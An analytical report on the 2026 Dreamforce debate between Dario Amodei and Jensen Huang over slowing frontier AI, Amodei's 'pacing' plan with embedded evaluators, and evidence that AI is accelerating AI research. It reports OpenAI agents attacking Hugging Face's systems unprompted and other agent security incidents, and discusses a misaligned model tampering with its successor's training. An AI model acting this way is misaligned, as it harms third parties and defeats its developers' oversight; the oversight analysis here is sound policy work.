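# Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development and Jensen Huang's case for speed at Dreamforce 2026

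## What Amodei and Huang said at Dreamforce

Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang disagreed about how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence (AI) when they spoke on 15 September 2026 at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defended the call he had made three days earlier for the makers of the most powerful AI systems to slow down. Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told companies to "run as fast as you can" and to stop only if they lose confidence in what they are building.

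Anthropic builds Claude, a family of AI models that write text and computer code, answer questions and operate other software. Nvidia designs the processors that many AI companies use to train and run such models. Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*, put Nvidia's value at $5 trillion. The host, Salesforce's chief executive Marc Benioff, interviewed both men. Salesforce sells software that businesses use to track their customers and sales, and it was launching products with Anthropic and Nvidia that day.

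Amodei's case for slowing down starts from the possibility that AI capabilities improve while alignment lags behind. A model's capabilities are what it can do, as distinct from how safely it does it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier companies are those that build such models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

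### From the essay to the keynote

The argument had been building for about a week. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and then Anthropic, had just left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of about 3,800 words. He uses "pacing" to mean slowing improvements in capabilities, without stopping training, so that safety work can keep up. In Ingham's summary, he warned that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since the summer, and that within six to twelve months it could be able to take over the "entire internet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. His plan starts with outside inspectors inside Anthropic, moves on to common standards among the leading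 developers and ends with international agreement. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly said they agreed with him. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* that Demis Hassabis of Google also expressed sympathy.

Huang first publicly questioned Amodei's proposal on Monday 14 September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, according to *刚刚，OpenAI与Anthropic CEO罕见同台，黄仁勋当场唱反调* (2026), a rather partisan account from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. While on stage there, he also took a call from President Donald Trump, who opposes regulating AI.

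Dreamforce opened the next day. More than 43,000 people had come to San Francisco for it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026). Benioff told the keynote audience that 10,000 people were in the room and 10 million were watching online, according to Stanciuc's *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco reported about 12,000 people in the room. Salesforce later published a video of the full keynote.

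### Amodei's story of the faulty brakes

Benioff interviewed Amodei first and Huang later in the same keynote, and the two did not debate each other. Amodei therefore had no chance in the keynote to answer any of Huang's remarks that sound like replies to him. 虎嗅网 billed the day as a fierce contest on a single stage, but acknowledged later in the same article that the executives never appeared in the same shot.

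Both men also had products to promote. Salesforce had advertised Amodei's session as a conversation about Claudeforce, a partnership that connects Claude to the customer data businesses keep in Salesforce. Nvidia's technology underlies Koa, a new Salesforce model that helps agents reason about the same sort of data. Albertson (2026), in *AI progress and responsibility*, interpreted the two appearances as a way to amplify those launches. But Kelly (2026), in *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*, reported that Amodei's recent comments on the pace of development dominated his session.

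Benioff asked Amodei what had shocked him most about the present state of things. "It's been the pace of the progress," Amodei answered, "not just of the technology but of the economic side of it." When Benioff also asked for his view on "the state of the AI industry and pacing", Amodei replied with a story about cars.

Amodei described a carmaker that believes it has the best safety record when a competitor has a safety incident, perhaps with its brakes. According to *AI巨头吵翻了！黄仁勋：AI不需要新法律* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, he said the company must still examine itself before blaming the competitor. ABC7 San Francisco quoted what he said next: "Let's look at our own record." The company may have escaped "this big high profile incident", he said, "but I'm sure we're not perfect." It should improve its practices, "recommit to transparency" and "invest more in safety." Then it should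 "organize the rest of the industry" and ask, as Kelly recorded it, "what can we do to set standards for everyone?"

Amodei named no rival. 虎嗅网 took the target to be OpenAI, whose agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, earlier in 2026 without anyone asking them to. That is the natural guess, since "this big high profile incident" fits the Hugging Face attack better than anything else in the news that month. The remark also applies to Anthropic. The "we" in Amodei's story starts as an imaginary carmaker and comes to mean Anthropic. His "I'm sure we're not perfect" was more than politeness, since Kelly counts Anthropic, along with OpenAI and Meta, among the companies whose agents had figured in recent security incidents.

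The story is an incomplete argument for slowing down, though. The carmaker checks its brakes, spends more on safety and calls its competitors together, but it does not delay its next model. A listener could accept the whole story and still think, much as Huang does, that AI companies should develop new systems as quickly as they can, provided they inspect them properly.

Amodei made the case for slowing in the rest of the interview, which is covered mostly by Korean and Chinese reports. 金融界 and 정 both report that he set out his sequence of company, industry and international action, and explained that slower development of frontier models does not mean a freeze. In support, he estimated that businesses have so far realised only 5 to 10 percent of the value of the AI they already have, so they would still have plenty to gain even if the models stopped improving. He would have had little reason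 to offer these reassurances unless he was defending a slowdown.

### Huang on safety, releases, laws and speed

Huang began by agreeing that safety comes first. He then called it an engineering problem and denied that companies have to trade off speed against it. The Korean and Chinese accounts agree on these points. 虎嗅网 also reports him saying that safety is not a legal question or a moral hypothetical. Neither 정 nor 金融界 includes those words, so the version without them is safer to attribute to him.

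If a company builds something and is "not confident in its functionality, capability or safety", he said, "then don't release it." He called this "a very obvious thing to do" and, according to ABC7 San Francisco, applied it to all companies, including Benioff's and his own. In this view, an AI model is a product like any other, and the firm that made it decides whether to hold it back.

In Stanciuc's transcription, Huang said, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations." Ingham quotes the same words, preceded by Huang's reason: "The market forces are already there." Huang thinks customers and competition will restrain a careless company, but people often quote only the part about laws and regulations, which makes him sound as if he thinks nothing will.

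The line about laws applies to little that Amodei is on record as saying that day. In the reported parts of his interview, he asked for better practice, shared standards and international discussion, but not for a statute. The line applies better to Altman, who had called the week before for American regulation and a compact between Washington and Beijing, as Gonzalez (2026) noted in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*.

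Reporters differ most over Huang's remark about speed, which made the day's headlines. In Ingham's account, Huang told companies to "run as fast as you can" and to "take a pause" if they ever feel that the work is out of control. 金融界 has a similar version, in which a company that finds its product unsafe stops to fix it. 虎嗅网 reports him as saying that an individual company with a faulty product should hold back, while the industry as a whole should run as fast as it can.

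In the English wording, the same "you" both runs and pauses, and Huang doesn't say what should happen if several companies feel out of control at once. In the Chinese version, he explicitly rules out a collective slowdown. That is probably a fair inference from the rest of what he said, given his remarks in Los Angeles the day before, but because it is an inference, the shorter English sentence is the better one to quote.

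It is similarly unclear what Huang thinks a company should slow down if it has doubts about its product. All three Chinese reports have him talking about pace, which was Amodei's word. In 金融界 he says that a company can adjust the pace of its *releases* until it is sure of the product. In 凤凰网's *AI安全之争愈演愈烈，黄仁勋：无需任何新法律* (2026), a story from the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, he says that a company can control the pace of *development*. 虎嗅网 prints "Pace yourself" in English and explains it as postponing a launch. Perhaps Huang said only that, or something near it, and the translators had to supply an object. The difference matters because a company that delays a release can still train its next model, and its staff and agents can still use the unreleased one. His "don't release it" suggests that he meant only releases, while "take a pause" could mean either.

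Neither man argued for a pause in the usual sense in AI policy debates, which is a complete but temporary stop to training models above some level of capability. Huang used the word to describe one company stopping over its own doubts, and Amodei explicitly said that he did not want development to stop.

The two positions overlap more than the coverage suggested. Both men put safety first and accept that a developer should sometimes hold back. In Amodei's story about a carmaker with bad brakes, Huang's advice would be for that company to keep its car off the road until it fixes them. Amodei would have the other carmakers treat the failure as a warning about their own cars and agree on a common standard. In his essay he goes further and asks AI developers to slow down together, before anyone has shown that the next model is defective. Much of the disagreement depends on the factual question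 of whether a fault in one company's system is evidence about everyone else's.

Huang spent the rest of his time on AI and employment. According to 凤凰网, he called the fear that AI will replace workers on a large scale complete nonsense. 정 reports that he predicted more jobs and more use of software.

Altman appeared separately with Benioff the same day. According to 虎嗅网, he said the public's fear of AI was reasonable and called the Hugging Face incident a "wake-up call", but he objected to companies that promise to slow down only if their rivals do. He then described a coming generation of AI that would work continuously in the background and act before anyone instructs it.

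Benioff's position on law was closer to Huang's. When ABC7 San Francisco asked him about Huang's remark, he said, "I think that we already have regulations around the models." He also said that the AI companies can set their own pace and must be held accountable, Stanciuc reported. The headline of an interview by Herrera (2026), *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*, sums up his message as "Regulate yourselves or get sued".

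### Whether Amodei renewed his call

Reporters gave incompatible accounts of the event. 凤凰网 reported that Amodei repeated his call to slow AI development, and Stanciuc also wrote that he argued for slowing down. Gonzalez saw opposing positions and "a growing rift in the industry". But *Dreamforce 2026* (2026), published by the French trade publication LeMagIT, reported that the leaders of the AI giants had unanimously rejected the idea of slowing down, which was not on the agenda, and that Amodei had merely left open a slight possibility of it.

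A reporter in the hall could understandably reach LeMagIT's conclusion. No executive on that stage is reported to have announced a delay, a limit on training or a date. In LeMagIT's reading, Altman, Huang and Benioff all preferred that the industry regulate itself. The most widely quoted part of Amodei's interview, the brake story, is about transparency, investment and standards. He does not say "slow" in the English quotations in ABC7 San Francisco and Kelly.

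"Unanimously" is still wrong. It doesn't describe Amodei, as LeMagIT partly concedes with its remark about an open door. It also describes Altman poorly, since he had endorsed Amodei's essay three days earlier and his complaint at Dreamforce was about companies that make their own restraint depend on other people's. More importantly, the accounts that go beyond the brake story show Amodei defending slower frontier development against the two objections a business audience would be most likely to raise, that it means stopping and that it would deprive them of the benefits of AI.

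Amodei did renew his call for a slowdown, as reported, but in milder terms. In the essay, he had written of damage on the scale of the whole internet within a year. In front of Salesforce's customers, he talked mainly about companies checking their own records and agreeing on standards, and he presented the slowdown as manageable for those customers.

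## What slowing down means in Amodei's proposal

Amodei said at Dreamforce that slower development would not mean a freeze, and his essay defines slowing down more fully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" while continuing to train them, and he expects progress to "still seem fast". Companies would also "take adequate time to align and safeguard their models", and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

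Pacing in this sense combines slower development with inspection. A company could slow down and waste the time, or pass every inspection while improving its models as quickly as before. Amodei wants both the slowdown and the inspection, though he is much more specific about the inspection.

The phrase was in use before Amodei's essay. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had already signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, calling on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week after the letter by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, covers what those tools might be. It defines pacing as controlling when companies develop AI above a specified level of capability. This helps clarify Amodei's definition because it focuses on capability rather than products or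 spending.

### Pauses, bans, late launches and slow adoption

In a follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he thinks it can be built safely. Some other supporters of pacing think it can include a pause. The AI Futures Project considers a temporary pause the simplest kind of pacing, lasting until the government has rules under which training can resume. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), one of the group's forecasters, writes that he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while Washington negotiates with China.

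Amodei is even further from wanting a permanent ban. He opens the September essay with the diseases he hopes AI will cure, and he hopes to gain only "an extra year or two". But he wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be made safe.

In the week of Amodei's essay, OpenAI postponed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards and make sure the model met a cybersecurity threshold, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Such a delay can be mistaken for pacing, but like the delayed releases Huang recommends, it changes when customers get a model, not how fast the company develops the next one.

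Amodei's plan would let diffusion, the spread of an existing technology into everyday use, continue at full speed. That is why he told Salesforce's customers how much value they had yet to get from the models they already have. In June he had even asked drug regulators to prepare for faster approval of medicines discovered with AI. In his view, a country whose businesses adopted AI slowly while its laboratories raced ahead would be doing the opposite of what it should.

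### The three steps

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who have continuing, employee-like access to an AI company's models, training and safety practices. He wants every frontier company to host a team of them, from an organization such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The team would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment in both finished models and the training that produces them.

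*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that evaluators at Anthropic would get the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (凤凰网, 2026), citing a CNBC report, adds that publication is subject to limited redactions. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic may remove, say, security details but not rewrite conclusions. How freely evaluators could publish depends largely on the scope of those redactions.

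Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks. Amodei concedes their weakness: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outsiders with access to the building could examine what Anthropic left out.

Employee-like access also lets evaluators start earlier. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late for some of the worst risks. A misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor while only the company's staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo maintains that testing the final version could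 not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing holds regardless.

A companion piece, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. It warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

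Critics have focused on that last possibility. Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that such supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, restrict its growth, force out its managers and in extreme cases close it. According to 凤凰网's account of the interview, Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report, with no legal power to prevent the training or release of a model. Hill said that if a company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore them, they look much like an internal compliance department. Karpf (2026) makes the same objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back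 them.

This is a good objection to embedded evaluators as a complete system of regulation, but Amodei proposes them only as a way to make any pacing commitment verifiable, and banking is a fair precedent for that. In June he had also asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Evaluators who could take their findings to an agency with that power would have some of the power of bank supervisors. Without such an agency, they have to rely on companies' fear of embarrassment, which may still have some effect. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models, told CNBC that evaluators have no veto but can make a company take an informed decision before release. Hill acknowledged that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses even with all their powers.

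Under the next step, which Amodei calls democratic coordination, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". This step is supposed to produce the slowdown. Amodei says that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support, and it is unclear whether antitrust enforcers would let rivals agree on their speed, as noted in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). By November he had given governments a larger role, restating the plan so that democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together.

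The final step is global coordination, in which the United States and other democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones where possible, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance. Nolan reports that they would start with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would restrict one use of AI without slowing the improvement of models, so it is better understood as a way for governments to get used to making agreements. In November Amodei named China as the counterpart and added that the United States should keep its export controls.

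Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order. Anthropic committed to only one of them on its own, the embedded evaluators, and called on governments to make other frontier companies match it. Altman endorsed the essay and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Hassabis was sympathetic but more guarded, writing that "the direction is correct" but that the "details need working through", The Business Times reported.

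Anthropic's unilateral commitment in September was to admit people who could tell whether a company was slowing down, so it did not oblige Anthropic to develop anything more slowly. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, called it the first time a laboratory had committed to unilateral measures without coordination, but described the measures as modest. Anthropic had earlier given a reason for not going further alone, which Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes at second hand: a pause by one laboratory would change which company was in front without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. The same reasoning applies, a little less strongly, to one company's decision to slow down.

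### How Amodei came to ask for a slowdown

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In his September essay Amodei writes that slowing or pausing "made little sense back then", because nobody could say how to use the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but researchers have plenty to study in today's models.

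I doubt this argument refutes the letter. Its signatories did say how the time should be used. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. That is similar to Amodei's own proposal for evaluators and common standards. He also defends pacing because society needs time for public deliberation, and legislators could have deliberated in 2023 regardless of what the models could do then. His argument is much stronger as an explanation of why alignment researchers would have gained little from six months.

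Amodei makes a separate argument about legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so early laws might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had run into this problem several times with its own voluntary safety policy. The company therefore supported laws, including California's SB 53 in 2025, that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents.

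As late as January 2026, according to Puel, Amodei thought slowing or stopping AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that month, he advised governments to "intervene as surgically as possible", as quoted in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

By June he thought disclosure was no longer enough. He proposed rules modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the model's release. He thought AI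 might "perhaps relatively soon" come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter measures, but he did not want to propose them before the evidence supported them.

Amodei's June proposal would have let companies improve their models as fast as they liked, provided each model passed its tests. By September he wanted the improvement itself to slow down, citing AI's growing role in its own development and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He also wanted democratic governments to approach authoritarian ones directly, whereas in June he had proposed a coalition of democracies that would deny advanced chips to its adversaries and gradually attract other countries to join.

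Ball calls the September essay "a real reversal". Amodei did reverse his view on slowing down, which he had thought impossible eight months before, but his objection to a pause has hardly changed. He still thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states overtake them, and he now believes a slowdown can be coordinated without giving up the American lead. The size of that lead therefore limits how much slowing he can consistently ask for.

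### Three hard cases

A company that trains new models at full speed but holds each one back for six months of safety work can't count as pacing, because Amodei's first worry is AI speeding up its own development. The company's models are improving as quickly as ever, and the one waiting for release may already be helping to build the next. The company does meet part of Amodei's definition, since it takes "adequate time to align and safeguard" what it sells and evaluators could confirm this. It also meets Huang's standard of not releasing a product until the company is confident in it.

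A company that uses its new model only internally is harder to spot. Its customers may think it has stopped improving while its researchers use a model far stronger than anything on sale, and its development may even be accelerating. Embedded evaluators would see this even though the public would not, which is a strong argument for having them. The June proposal left a gap here because it concerned the release of models. Lifland quotes a passage from the November essay in which Amodei closes the gap by proposing that governments be able to block the training and internal use of frontier models as well as their commercial release.

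The remaining case is a company that cuts its computing power but finds better algorithms. A company's gains from training depend roughly on the product of its computing power, C, and the efficiency of its algorithms, A. If it halves C and doubles A, C × A is unchanged and the company progresses as fast as before, but an inspector who counted only chips would report a 50 percent slowdown.

### The quantity to limit

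All three cases have this result because Amodei's definition concerns capability. His hope for an extra year or two then means that models would reach some critical level of capability one or two years later than they would at full speed. No inspector can measure that delay, because the full-speed date belongs to a world where nobody slowed down. A working rule would have to limit something else in the hope that the delay follows.

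Amodei does not name the quantity to be limited, either in the definition or in his summary of democratic coordination. The phrase "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" gives no unit, and "unchecked" is ambiguous. If it means that nobody has verified the safety work, a company with satisfied evaluators could go as fast as it liked, and the limit would amount to an inspection requirement. If it means something more like "unrestrained", even careful companies would face a speed limit.

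Computing power is the easiest thing to count. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that frontier research needs large amounts of it from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments significant leverage. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to serving outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving 5 percent for improving capabilities. They would have to publish most of the safety research, so a company that disguised capabilities work as safety research would be giving the results to its competitors. Auditors could check these shares without judging how dangerous any model is. But algorithms would still improve, and the group itself says that a fixed share delays progress mostly at relatively low levels of capability, when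 extra time is less valuable.

The group also considers limiting which models may do AI research. For example, a company might be allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This matters for internal use, because the public would probably get each model before the company could use it to help build its successors. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, which the group thinks they could do with some practice.

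A limit on assessed risk would be closest to what Amodei means by safety keeping up. Outside assessors would estimate the danger of a company's operations over a coming period, and the company could go faster if it became safer. The AI Futures Project's example is a ceiling of 1 percent existential risk per month, which it admits is enormously high compared with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour that aviation regulators accept. The estimates would be subjective. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

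By November Amodei had become more specific. Lifland, who prefers limits on computing power, reports that Amodei sees more promise in blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Amodei also proposed a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An evaluator could check the length of the wait against the dates in the company's usage records.

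Lifland estimates that if the waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period substantially. At its initial length, though, it would probably provide only a fraction of the year or two he hopes to gain.

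## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Amodei wants extra time partly because he thinks AI has begun to speed up its own development. In his September essay, he attributes the faster progress since the summer mainly to "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". He calls this recursive self-improvement, a process in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. He warns that, if left unchecked, it "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

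Amodei argues that capabilities are improving faster because AI now does much of the work of building AI. On his account, safety work does not speed up as much, so the gap between what models can do and what people know about controlling them will keep growing unless companies slow capabilities down. The claim about safety work is the weakest part of his argument, and he only implies it with the word "outrun".

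### How the loop works

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of self-improving AI to I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines.

Amodei writes that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen", but his own company uses the term more strictly. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and write that "we are not there yet". The two statements are compatible if Amodei means the early part of the process, in which people still direct the work.

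*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published in September 2026, describes how OpenAI's researchers improve its models. They think of an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, watch the training run for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merge what works into the company's main models. If an agent takes over some of the coding, a researcher can try more ideas in a month and find more improvements. The next model is then better or arrives sooner, and it can take over harder parts of the work. This loop speeds up only if the help each new model gives to research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

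The parts of AI research that AI cannot speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI makes a share *p* of the work go *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If half the work goes ten times as fast, the whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the whole would go only twice as fast.

Much of the remaining research time is spent waiting. An AI agent may write the code for an experiment in an hour, but the experiment still needs processors and may take days to run. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease, and the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of its researchers' time.

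Tasks whose results are hard to check also limit how much AI can speed up its own development. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, notes that this method is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

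### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026 Claude had written 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, according to company figures that Salvaggio cites. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But research progress is harder to measure than code output, and doesn't necessarily increase in proportion to it.

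OpenAI's September figures cover more of the research process. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. People still chose the priorities and judged the results, and high-level planning was a tiny fraction of the agents' output. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's chief scientist hoped for a slowdown even as the company published this progress.

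OpenAI updated its figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours unaided, up from 23 percent in March. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, four times the August figure.

The "jagged" in the title refers to differences between types of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models for users. For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If it did the same in November, the 46 percent figure is weak evidence of how agents perform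 on work that is hard to judge.

These figures support Amodei's claim that AI does much of the work of building AI, if "work" means carrying out research and not deciding what to research.

### Whether progress has become faster

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's outside evaluation of Anthropic. METR examined the company's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

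METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of this judgement rests on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look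 too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. The company could still be improving its models only twice as fast, since by the formula above, a twelvefold gain on 55 percent of the work would double the overall speed.

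Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

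Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

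METR's findings support Amodei's claim that AI is now the main cause of faster progress at his company. They offer less support for the word "drastically", because the low end of METR's estimate is barely an acceleration. METR also dates the start of the acceleration to late 2025, well before the summer Amodei mentions, though AI may have become the main cause only later.

Mowshowitz says METR's assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He writes that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. He quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. Both forecasts depend on recent trends continuing, so they are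 not independent evidence of the acceleration.

### What time horizons measure

METR also tracks progress by time horizon. A model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. In June, Favaro and Clark had put the doubling time at roughly four months, down from an earlier seven.

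The trend is more reliable than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the true value of the 27-hour estimate could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

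The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Models therefore went from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This casts more doubt on comparisons with the early years of the trend than on the recent doublings, which happened at time horizons well above 30 minutes.

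The research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR's November tests partly support this warning. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR also found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

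*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs inside companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. This gap is a good reason not to treat 27 hours as the length of an ordinary task a manager could assign to AI. The gap does not show that progress inside the companies has stopped, since OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

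### Whether slower progress would still seem fast

Amodei says that paced progress "will still seem fast". Time horizons allow a rough test of this claim. If they double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. At half that pace, doubling every 7.2 months, they still grow about threefold.

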